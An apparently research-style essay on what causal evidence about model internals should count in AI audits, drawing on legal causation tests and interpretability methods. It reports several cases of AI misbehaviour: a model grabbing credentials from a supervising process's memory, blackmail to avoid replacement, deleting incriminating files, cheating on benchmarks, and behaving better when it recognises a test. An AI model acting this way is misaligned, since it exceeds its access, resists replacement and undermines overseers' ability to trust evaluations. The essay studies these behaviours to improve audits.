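# What standard of causal evidence about model internals should count in AI audits

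## Background: model internals, audits and legal cause

In an AI audit, someone independent examines an AI model, or the company that develops it, and reports findings against stated criteria. Most findings concern how the model behaves on certain inputs. Interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, has made it possible for auditors to also attribute that behaviour to something inside the model. Courts have long had to decide whether one thing caused another, and they have developed tests for doing so. Those tests are a natural place to look when deciding what an auditor should have to show.

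The same audit finding can come in three versions:

- The model took a forbidden action.
- A certain internal state was present when the model took the forbidden action.
- That internal state made the model take the forbidden action.

An auditor can use logs to establish whether the model acted, but needs to measure the model's internals to establish whether a given internal state was present. Only the claim that the state caused the action is a causal claim about internals, and it needs a different kind of evidence.

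The AI developer Anthropic described an incident involving an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in the model's April 2026 system card, its published account of the model's tests and risks. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials to sign and said so, and the user replied that it had managed before. The model then searched the file system for access tokens and finally tried to extract them from the live memory of the process supervising it. During the search, an internal signal that the researchers had labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off, and it peaked when the model proposed tools for reading that memory.

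The presence of the signal did not show whether it made the search more or less likely. When the researchers strongly amplified the signal, the search largely stopped because the model flagged the task as unsafe and declined to go on. Weakening the signal also reduced the search, because the model never considered looking there and pursued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification raised the rate of misbehaviour and stronger amplification lowered it.

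Developers also report that something is represented inside a model without claiming that it affects behavior. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported interpretability analyses indicating that the model is aware, while taking some reckless or destructive actions, that they are transgressive. This does not establish whether the awareness encouraged the actions, restrained them or had no effect.

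### How a transformer turns input into output

Most large language models today are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A typical layer has attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately.

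Layers do not overwrite the vector they receive. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, describes the attention step as a plain sum of the outputs of all the heads in the layer:

new vector = old vector + head₁ + head₂ + … + headₙ

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, a picture that dates back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). McCormick (2025) describes the output vector as the input vector plus a weighted sum of everything the heads and neurons contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses the scores to choose the next token.

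A component is any part of the model that a researcher can single out and alter, such as a head, a layer or a neuron. Its activation is the set of numbers it produces on one input. Anyone with the model's files can record every activation exactly. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out that in this sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a neural network, and that we can measure and change its parts more precisely than anyone can with brains or economies. We still lack a faithful translation of those facts into terms a person can use. For example, a regulator can't use the fact that neuron 4,012 had the value 0.7. It would help them to know whether the model recognised that it was breaking a rule, but that is much harder to establish.

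### Methods that observe and methods that intervene

Some interpretability methods only read activations. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from them. To build one for refusal, a researcher records activations on prompts the model refused and prompts it answered, then trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart.

Other methods look for features. A feature is a direction in the activations, roughly a fixed pattern across many numbers, that researchers take to stand for a concept. Single neurons make poor units for this purpose because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that tries to untangle them. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard form. For an activation x, the tool computes a longer list of feature values f and then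 tries to rebuild x from it:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then label each feature, typically by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The "unsafe and risky code" signal was one such feature.

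Probes and sparse autoencoders observe the model without changing it, which limits the claims they can support. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as an example. If a probe on some layer predicts refusal, this shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both the layer's activations and the refusal.

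Even the claim that something is present in a model can be mistaken. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions in a dead salmon that predicted social emotions.

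In an intervention, a researcher fixes a chosen activation at a new value and reruns the model, letting it compute everything downstream as usual.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with another value. Cirillo and colleagues list the usual choices: zero, the component's average over a dataset, or its value on a different input.

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate it on a network that classifies sounds. They ran the network on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and one of rain, then repeated the rain run with the output of the first feed-forward module taken from the vacuum cleaner run. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's classification changed. Patching the second or third module instead also changed the classification.

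Steering adds or subtracts a direction in the activations to strengthen or weaken the concept it represents. For Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then extracted a direction for each emotion from the activations those stories produced. In a fictional test, an early version of the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The "desperate" direction spiked as the model decided to blackmail him. The researchers used steering to test whether the direction caused the behaviour. Without steering, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of cases. Adding the "desperate" direction raised the rate, and adding the "calm" direction lowered it. This is evidence of causal influence, but only on the rate of blackmail across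 many runs.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out one task. Researchers usually find and check circuits by intervening on the model, but the field's terminology doesn't show whether they did. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". The narrowest requires a causal claim about a model's intermediate steps, while broader uses cover any study of the internals or even the whole field. An auditor who receives "mechanistic evidence" should therefore ask what the researchers changed in the model, if anything.

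Intervening on a model's internals shows how the altered model behaves. Inferring what the unaltered model did requires further conditions, which researchers call identification assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists several, including that patching does not activate a parallel circuit that was inactive in the original run.

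### Factual cause and proximate cause

Lawyers in the Anglo-American tradition usually split causation into two requirements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains. The first is factual cause. Under the dominant test, called the but-for test, the defendant's action is a factual cause of the harm if the victim would not have suffered it without that action. The second is proximate cause, which many lawyers now call the scope of liability. It concerns which of the harms a person factually caused they should be liable for.

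An old American railroad rule shows the difference. When a railroad's sparks set a house alight and the fire spread through the town, courts for a time held the railroad liable only for the houses the sparks had lit directly, though nobody doubted that the sparks had led to the rest of the damage. Courts justified the limit as protection for a young industry that full liability might have ruined. Not every rule of proximate cause is so openly based on policy, and legal theorists disagree about whether some of them track real causal facts.

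Findings about model internals concern factual cause. Experiments on a model's computation can provide evidence about whether a feature contributed to an action, but they cannot determine whether the developer, the business that deployed the model or the user should pay for the damage, which is a question about the scope of liability.

Even for factual causation, a finding about a model's internals covers only part of what a lawsuit needs. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that a claimant generally has to show that the defendant was the factual, or but-for, cause of the injury. This involves linking the defendant's conduct to the model, the model's internal state to its action, and the action to the harm. An audit finding about internals is evidence for the second link.

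### Which causal relation, and how sure

A "standard" of causal evidence can mean the causal relation that someone must show, for example that the harm would not have happened without the act. It can also mean how sure the decision-maker must be that the relation held, which lawyers call the standard of proof. Most civil cases require only that a claim be more likely true than not, while a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

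Suppose a defendant wrongly destroys a ship's life preserver, and a crewman later falls overboard and drowns. The but-for question is whether he would have lived if the life preserver had been there. This is hard to prove, because somebody would have had to think of the life preserver, throw it in time and throw it far enough. A legal system can demand more or less certainty about the answer without changing the causal relation that must be proved. It can also change the required causal relation without changing the standard of proof. When the US Supreme Court insisted on but-for cause in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), it left the criminal standard of proof unchanged.

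In practice, the question of what must be proved can get mixed up with the question of how certain the proof must be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when courts cannot establish but-for cause with enough certainty, they sometimes in effect require only that the act was necessary for the harm to have been as likely as it was. This changes what is being proved, although it looks like leniency about proof. Auditors face the same temptation. An auditor who writes "contributed to" because the evidence for "caused" was thin has made a different claim, and should provide evidence for that claim.

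Existing proposals for AI audits deal mainly with how certain auditors can be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The levels rise as auditors get more access to non-public information and rely less on the company's own statements, and at the highest level auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The levels don't specify what causal relation an audit must establish. An auditor could be extremely confident that a feature was active during a forbidden action and still have no evidence that the feature made a difference to the action.

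### Why a court's test may not suit an audit

Legal tests for causation serve the purposes of the law, which people disagree about. If tort and criminal law exist to do justice for past wrongs, then "cause" should pick out whoever brought about the harm. Many legal economists think instead that liability should give people incentives to behave well in future. On that view, an activity's having raised the probability of the harm may be enough.

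Diakopoulos (2026) writes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audit information can help assign responsibility after the fact and can also inform policy about what needs preventing. An auditor's question after an incident is close to a court's, but before a release it is quite different. If one fire burns down a house before a second fire reaches it, the person who lit the second fire is not liable for the house. By contrast, if either of two mechanisms inside a model can produce a forbidden action, an auditor judging whether the model is safe needs to know about both.

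A ruling on what caused a particular death is about a fixed event, whereas models and the software around them keep changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold.

Courts often rely on common sense to judge legal cause, and auditors should be slow to do the same. *AUDITA* (2026), which describes a method for tracing bad outcomes in systems of several AI agents, borrows a legal test but rejects the intuitions that often come with it, because people's judgments of responsibility shift with how salient a contributor appears. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" is highly salient whatever it does, so the label alone may lead auditors to hold it responsible.

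However, an auditor with the right access can rerun a model on the same input with one component changed, whereas a court cannot put the life preserver back and let the crewman fall in again. This seems a good reason to expect more of auditors than of courts on some points, especially when a developer has made the experiment possible and the auditor has not run it.

### A toy model

Much of the comparison between law and interpretability is easier to follow with a very small model. Let each component i make a contribution cᵢ, positive or negative, to a total score:

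S = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

The model takes the forbidden action if and only if S is at least 1. Removing a component means setting its contribution to 0, unless an example gives another value.

Suppose component A contributes 0.8, B contributes 0.4 and C contributes −0.1. Then S = 1.1 and the model takes the forbidden action. An auditor who only observes will find all three components active. Removing A lowers S to 0.3 and removing B lowers it to 0.7, so either removal prevents the action. Removing C raises S to 1.2, so C was counteracting the action even though it was active at the time.

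The toy model's sum is a fair sketch of how components write to the residual stream, but components in a real transformer also read what earlier components wrote, so removing one can change what the others contribute. Geiger and colleagues compare these non-linear dynamics to the weather or an economy. Real models also usually choose their tokens partly at random, so an intervention often changes how frequently an action occurs, whereas in the toy model it would switch the action on or off. Unless an example states otherwise, removing one component from the toy model leaves the other contributions unchanged.

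## The but-for test and the removal of a component

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, states the but-for test in section 26. Conduct is a factual cause of harm if "the harm would not have occurred absent the conduct." The harm may also have any number of other causes, innocent or wrongful, known or unknown.

Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact*, a chapter for law students, describes an insurer that tried to get around the but-for test. A drunk driver ran a stop sign and hit another car, and the injured passenger's lawyers asked the driver's insurer to admit that running the stop sign had caused the collision. The insurer refused, arguing that the cause might have been the drinking, the speed or inattention, and that nobody really knew. The trial judge penalised the insurer, and the appeal court was not persuaded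 by its philosophical doubts. A developer might similarly object that many other parts of the model contributed to a forbidden action. That may well be true, but it doesn't refute a but-for finding about one part.

### Proving what would have happened

The example of the destroyed life preserver comes from a real case, *New York Cent. R. v. Grimstad* (Second Circuit Court of Appeals, 1920), in which the railroad had never put a life buoy on the barge. The barge was lying at a pier when a tug bumped it. The captain's wife came out of the cabin and found her husband, who could not swim, in the water about ten feet away, holding up his hands. She ran back for a small line, but he had disappeared by the time she returned.

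The jury found the railroad negligent, but the appeal judges threw the case out. No evidence showed that the captain's wife would have fetched a buoy any sooner than she fetched the line, that she would have thrown it within his reach, that he would have seized it, or that it would have kept him from drowning. The judges wrote that the jury had only "pure conjecture and speculation" to go on. They did accept some counterfactual reasoning, since they thought a jury might well conclude that a rail on a ship's deck would have stopped someone falling overboard in the dark. A buoy, unlike a rail, works only if several people do several things correctly.

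Besides this difficulty of proof, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty of meaning, which would remain even if everybody knew all the facts. To ask what would have happened without an act, we have to imagine something in its place. If the defendant had not destroyed the life preserver, perhaps the heavy seas would have destroyed it instead. Or perhaps she would have left it alone because she had already pushed the victim overboard when nobody was around to throw it. These alternatives are silly, but the words "but for the defendant's act" do not exclude them. The test relies on people agreeing about which alternative is most like the real world.

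### Ablation as a but-for test that can be run

A model looks like a much better subject for this test than a barge. The argument goes as follows:

1. A model's weights, its input and its random draws together determine everything it computes.
2. An auditor can replace one component's activation and let the model compute the rest as usual.
3. If the forbidden action disappears on the rerun, the model would not have taken it without the component. If the action remains, the model would have taken it anyway.
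4. So an auditor can find out by experiment whether the component was a but-for cause.

The claim about determinism holds up well for a single pass through the network. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes neural networks as complete causal graphs, which fully explain how any valid input becomes an output. Random token choice is only a small obstacle, because an auditor can record and reuse the random draws, or set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick the highest-scoring token.

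Longer runs are harder to test because an agent's actions also depend on things outside the model. In the Claude Mythos Preview incident, the user told the model that it had managed to sign changes before. If an altered model had worded its first message differently, the user might have replied differently, and someone would have to make up that reply because no log contains it. In its automated audits, Anthropic has another model play the other side of the conversation. This is sensible, but the result then depends partly on how that other model replies, much as the result in *Grimstad* depended on what the captain's wife would have done with a buoy.

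Reusing the random draws also helps less as the run goes on. Once the altered model writes one different token, it computes every later token from a different text, and the same draw can select a different token. So for a long run, the auditor will usually have to compare how often the action occurs with and without the component.

### What goes in the component's place

An auditor can replace a component, but the result depends on the replacement. The toy model has two components, h₁ = 0.7 and h₂ = 0.4. Their total, S = 1.1, is above the threshold of 1, so the model takes the forbidden action. Suppose h₁ averages 0.65 over a large set of inputs and is 0.5 on a harmless request that otherwise closely matches the original.

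| Replacement for h₁ | What the auditor is asking | S | Forbidden action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if h₁ had written nothing? | 0.4 | No |
| Its average, 0.65 | What if h₁ had written what it usually writes? | 1.05 | Yes |
| Its value on the matched request, 0.5 | What if h₁ had responded as it does to that request? | 0.9 | No |

All of these results are correct. The action stops whenever the value that replaces h₁'s is below 0.6, since h₂ supplies the other 0.4. Most of h₁'s contribution is also present on an ordinary input, and only 0.05 of it is specific to this one. If an auditor reports that h₁ was a but-for cause without saying what replaced it, readers can't tell whether the claim is true, because that depends on the replacement.

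Mueller notes that interpretability researchers generally don't regard zero as a principled replacement value, except for units whose default value is zero. The main example is sparse autoencoder features, which are zero on most inputs.

The effect of resampling depends heavily on the input that supplies the new value. In one of Mueller's examples, the inputs are "The manager", where the correct next word is "is", and "The managers", where it is "are". If a researcher copies a head's activation from the plural input into the singular one, the change affects only whatever information the head carries about number, because the inputs are otherwise the same. If the researcher takes the activation from an unrelated text instead, number changes along with the topic, the style and everything else the head responds to.

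Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these choices on one scale. They gave four open models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked for a verdict on each. Let m be the midpoint between a component's activations on the two statements, and let Δ be its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the original. A replacement value v then amounts to a dose of

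λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

At λ = 1 the component keeps its original value. At λ = 0 its value is halfway between its values for the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them. At λ = −1 it has the partner's value.

For h₁ in the toy model, m = 0.6 and Δ = 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. Replacing h₁ with the matched value gives λ = −1, a complete swap. Replacing it with the average gives λ = 0.5, which leaves a good part of the original signal in place. Replacing it with zero gives λ = −6, far beyond the swap. If h₁ had been 0.7 on one input and −0.7 on the other, zero would have been exactly neutral.

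Ahmad and colleagues found this unevenness in real models. Zero replacement and average replacement gave a different dose for every pair of statements, and the experimenter didn't control the dose because the data determined it. The average was roughly neutral across the dataset but could be far from neutral on a particular pair, especially when the component's two activations were close together. An auditor investigating one incident therefore can't rely on the errors averaging out. The study covers only true-or-false verdicts read from a single token, but the arithmetic applies to any component an auditor replaces.

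In law, the rule that someone broke can help in choosing the replacement. In one case, a speeding train reached a certain spot just as a tree fell there, and the tree hit the train. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one way to handle such a case is to ask only about the negligent aspect of the driving. The test is then whether the tree would have hit the train if the driver had obeyed the speed limit, and nobody has to imagine a world without the train.

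There is no such rule for what an attention head should have output. The closest equivalent is the wording of the audit finding. If an auditor claims that a model acted because it recognised that a request came from an administrator, the natural replacement is the component's value on the same request from an ordinary user. A finding that "the component mattered" is too vague to determine a replacement, which is a good reason not to accept it.

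### Values the model would never produce

Suppose that h₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.8 on every input anyone has tried. Setting it to zero then puts the toy model in a state it has not entered on any of those inputs. The action does stop, but that may be poor evidence about how the model works in normal use. The problem is worse in a real transformer because its later layers learned to work with the activations that earlier layers normally produce, and they may do nearly anything when given others.

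Ahmad and colleagues observed a mild version of this. For most of the later components they tested, the contribution to the verdict changed roughly linearly as the dose went from 1 to −1. The response levelled off beyond a complete swap, so they claim linearity only for the range that natural activations cover. An auditor who tested only by setting activations to zero might be measuring outside that range without knowing it.

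Taking replacement values from real inputs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If h₁ and h₂ always rise and fall together, h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.4 may never occur together on any input, even though each value is ordinary by itself. An auditor can at least check how unusual the altered activations are and whether the result holds with a smaller change.

### Too many causes

The argument's last premise, that the rerun is decisive, does not hold. If the action still occurs without the component, the component may still have caused it in the original run, because a duplicate or backup may have produced it in the rerun. If the action disappears, the component made a difference, but so did a great many other components.

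Lawyers call this the problem of overinclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia's examples include oxygen in the air over England, timber in Scotland and the obesity of Henry VIII, without which England probably would not have defeated the Spanish Armada. Nobody would call these causes of the Armada's defeat. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a railroad wrongly delayed a train, and a flood hit it much later and much further down the track. The flood would not have damaged the train without the delay, yet it seems wrong to blame the delay for the damage.

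Everything a transformer's later layers do depends on its early layers, as a fire depends on oxygen. An auditor who disables the first layer of a model that steals credentials will probably get nonsense instead of the theft. The first layer is therefore a but-for cause of nearly every forbidden action the model takes, but it is also a but-for cause of nearly every recipe and poem the model writes, so the finding doesn't help explain the forbidden actions.

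Courts avoid much of this trouble because they start from allegedly wrongful conduct and can later limit how far liability extends. An auditor starts with thousands of components and cannot use wrongdoing to narrow them down. The auditor could reasonably require a specific effect instead. Removing the component should stop the forbidden action while leaving the model able to do its ordinary work, and comparable removals of other components should not have the same effect.

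Mueller points out that but-for dependence doesn't always carry along a causal chain, so tracing a cause backwards one link at a time can mislead. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and ducking saves the hiker's life. The boulder didn't save the hiker's life, because the hiker would also have survived without it. In the same way, component A may change component B, and B may change the output, without A making any difference to the output. An auditor who wants to claim that A caused the action has to test A's effect on the action directly.

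But such tests can miss how the model arrives at an intermediate step. Mueller looked at how a small model, Pythia 70M, continues numbered lists. Earlier researchers had kept only features that affected the final answer, and their diagram contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with nothing leading into it. Mueller instead measured effects on that feature and found earlier features that detected particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. An auditor who only needs to know what to disable can ignore these earlier features, but they matter more for predicting whether the behaviour will appear on new inputs.

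### Suppressing the recognition of a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Developers therefore have a practical reason to ask the but-for question of whether the model would have behaved as well if it had not recognised the test. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an early attempt to answer this question by intervening on the model.

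The main experiment used 100 prompts that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without any intervention, the model said more than 80% of the time that it seemed to be in a test, and it never misbehaved. The researchers then chose 14 directions in the activations that might represent or support this recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". They made the other four by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt, for example one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. They suppressed one direction at a time, at every token, with the temperature set to 0.

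Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. For some directions, the rate of misbehaviour rose from zero to as much as 8–9%, but for most it rose to between 1% and 5% or did not change. As a control, the researchers altered the model along ten randomly chosen features, which reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4, with no intervention, misbehaved on about 11% of the prompts.

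In one scenario, the model could delete incriminating files without leaving a record. Normally it refused emphatically. When the "testing versus conversation" direction was suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its original answer had not mentioned a test, so Anthropic took the change as suggestive evidence that unspoken recognition of the test had contributed to the refusal.

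The random features are the best part of the design because they make it unlikely that just any disturbance of this size would produce misbehaviour. However, the researchers matched their size only to the other sparse autoencoder features. The file deletion came from one of the four contrast directions, which varied in size, so it lacks an equally good control. The researchers also tuned the suppression strength to make the effects as large as possible without garbling the output, so the 8–9% is closer to an upper figure than a typical one.

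Steering also has a replacement problem, because suppressing a direction this way pushes the activations the opposite way, in this case towards "an AI having a conversation with a user", rather than just setting the direction to zero. The experiment therefore shows what the model does when pushed away from the idea of a test, which may differ from what it would do if the idea had never come up.

Anthropic considered other explanations. The directions might represent something about ethics as well as recognition of tests, although neither the contrasting prompts nor the feature labels referred to good or bad behaviour. In the deletion example, the model did not reason aloud about whether to delete the files, so the intervention may just have made its reasoning worse.

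The effect also varied between sets of prompts. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent, or one to a few cases. On prompts about financial crime, it stayed at zero. An earlier version of the model reacted more strongly and in some cases misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. This seems right for the prompts where behaviour changed, but a general claim about the model would need testing in a wider range of situations.

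Anthropic repeated the experiment in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 and added tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic as reporting modest increases in some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever deploys the model. The model might therefore help with misuse more often outside tests. But checking whether a request is a test might also be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would check with real users too. Both readings fit the but-for result, and suppression alone can't settle whether the cause would be present after release.

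The suppression also reduced Opus 4.6's statements about being tested more than it reduced the model's unspoken recognition of being tested. If some of that recognition remained, a small change in behaviour is weak evidence that recognition has little effect.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary, the model again cooperated more with misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Even with the suppression, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it.

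Anthropic was also getting better at detecting when a model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. This tool helped them find such cases during the audit of Opus 4.6.

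The November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a score based on such readings. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the recognition to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

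The score's definition is causal: the model "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice." But a judge connects the awareness to a choice without removing the awareness to see whether the choice changes. cheema complains, fairly, that the card has little or nothing on whether recognition made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The 43% cannot be compared with the 8–9% from 2025 to show that the effect grew, because the older figure measures a change in behaviour and the newer one measures how often a judge saw a connection.

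Outsiders can run a but-for test on the input without access to the model's internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the older Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment. Still, the comparison is clear, and it didn't require forcing an unnatural value into the network. The result shows what happens when someone tells Fable 5.2 about a test. It doesn't show whether the model already suspected a test in the runs without the line, or whether it would have cheated more without that suspicion.

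## Several causes at once: duplicate, backup and many small causes

If an auditor removes a component, reruns the model and finds that it still takes the forbidden action, the component may nevertheless have contributed to that action. Outside neural networks, it is usually right to infer that one event did not cause another if the other would have happened anyway. The judges in the UK Supreme Court's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021) agreed that this holds in the vast majority of cases, in law and in ordinary life, but they decided their own case differently because a great many causes had acted together.

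Such cases are rare in court but may be common in audits. Mueller notes that researchers can delete parts of a trained network, or train a smaller network to imitate it, without losing much performance. This suggests that different parts of a network often do overlapping work.

### Duplicates: two fires at once

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920), sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with another fire of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. Either fire would have been enough on its own, so neither was a but-for cause. The court still held that the railway had caused the damage, and later lawyers often explained the result by calling its fire a "substantial factor".

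The American Law Institute keeps the but-for test as its general rule but supplements it in section 27 of the Restatement. When each of several acts would alone have caused the harm at the same time, "each act is regarded as a factual cause of the harm." The law professor Kohn writes in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* that few modern cases rely on *Anderson*, perhaps because modern forensics seldom finds that two causes were truly simultaneous. In a transformer, simultaneous causes are common because all the heads in a layer work in parallel.

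Lawyers still argue about the legal consequences when one of the two fires was nobody's fault. Sebok explains in *Damages* that section 27 still treats the wrongdoer as a cause in that case but leaves the amount of damages to other rules, and that a later draft on remedies takes no position on the amount. Auditors can ignore this dispute because the concept of fault doesn't apply to a model's components.

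The toy model can have the same structure. Let h₁ = 1.2 and h₂ = 1.1, so that S = 2.3. Removing h₁ leaves a score of 1.1 and removing h₂ leaves 1.2, so the model takes the forbidden action either way. Removing both reduces the score to 0 and stops the action. An auditor who removes one component at a time and records only whether the action occurred will wrongly clear both.

### Backups: the fire that arrives second

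If the second fire reaches the house after the first has burned it down, philosophers call this preemption. The first fire still isn't a but-for cause, because without it the second would have burned the house down a little later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law holds the person who started the first fire liable, but not the person who started the second.

A later event that would have caused the same loss can still affect the amount of damages. Sebok imagines a basketball player with a five-year contract worth $1 million a year. A careless cyclist ends the player's career, and a year later, just before the trial, something else happens that would have ended it too. Under the draft rules, the cyclist pays $1 million if the later event was natural and $5 million if it was another person's wrongdoing. Sebok doesn't see why the two amounts should differ. But in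 both cases the cyclist caused the injury, and the later event affects only the damages.

In the toy version, h₁ = 1.1, and h₂ contributes nothing while h₁ is active but 1.05 once h₁ is removed. In the original run, S = 1.1. Removing h₁ alone lowers S to 1.05, so the action continues. Removing h₂ alone changes nothing, and removing both stops the action.

These are the same yes-or-no results as for the duplicates, so an auditor can't tell from removals alone whether a component is a duplicate or a backup. An auditor with access to the activations can look this up in the original run, whereas a fire investigator has to work out from the ashes which fire came first. In that run, h₂ was writing 1.1 to the total in the duplicate case and nothing in the backup case.

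### Many small causes: the bus and the cliff

The *Arch* case was about business insurance during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many policies covered losses that followed an outbreak of disease within 25 miles of the premises. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same national restrictions even without any cases within that radius, so the local cases had not caused the loss.

The judges accepted that the government probably would have done so. But about 20 circles of this size would cover England. If the insurers' argument works for one circle, it works for all of them, which would mean that no cases anywhere caused the restrictions.

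The judges used an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton to explain why the but-for test fails here. Twenty people push a bus over a cliff, although 13 or 14 would have been enough. No one person was necessary or sufficient, yet it would be absurd to conclude that nobody's pushing destroyed the bus. Similarly, if all the directors of a company vote to sell a dangerous product when a majority would have been enough, each vote is still a cause. The court held that every case of Covid-19 up to the date of a restriction was an equally effective cause of the restriction, so a policyholder needed to show only one case inside the circle.

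Suppose twenty components in the toy model contribute 0.075 each, for a total of 1.5. Removing any one leaves 1.425, so the action still happens. An auditor has to remove seven to stop it, because fourteen components contribute enough for the action (1.05) and thirteen don't (0.975).

Nobody has settled how small a contribution can be and still count. Richard Wright, another legal scholar, argued that even a teaspoon of water added to a flood contributes to it, but that nobody should be liable for so little. The judges thought that whether one of very many events counts as a cause "must always depend on the context in which the question is asked," and didn't accept that this was purely a question of fact.

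This seems right for audits too. Hundreds of components in a large model may each make any given action slightly more likely. A developer couldn't do much with a list that called them all causes. It would be more useful for the auditor to name the group and report how much of it must be removed before the action stops.

### Two tests for causes that are not but-for causes

Under Wright's NESS test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. To apply the test, an auditor picks actual conditions that were together sufficient for the action, then asks whether they would still be sufficient without the component.

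The duplicates h₁ and h₂ are both NESS causes, because each is a sufficient set by itself and is necessary to that set. Any fourteen of the twenty small components form a sufficient set, and all fourteen are necessary to it. Every component belongs to some set of fourteen, so all twenty are NESS causes.

The backup case needs more care because the model's wiring is also an actual condition, and it seems to guarantee the action by itself. If h₁ is active, the model acts, and if h₁ is missing, h₂ takes over and the model still acts. On that reading, h₁ is never necessary. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), which gives a formal version of the NESS test, points out that when a shot kills someone before poison can, the analysis needs a variable whose value depends on which of the two killed them. In the toy model, this variable is h₂'s output, which was 0, so the route through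 h₂ was not used. A sufficient set should only work by steps that really took place, so h₁ is a NESS cause and h₂ isn't.

The modified Halpern-Pearl definition comes from computer science and has three conditions. A set of components X caused the outcome if:

1. X had its actual values and the outcome actually occurred.
2. There is some set W of other components such that, with W frozen at the values it had in the original run, changing X prevents the outcome.
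3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

W can be empty, and in that case changing X prevents the outcome without any freezing, as in the but-for test.

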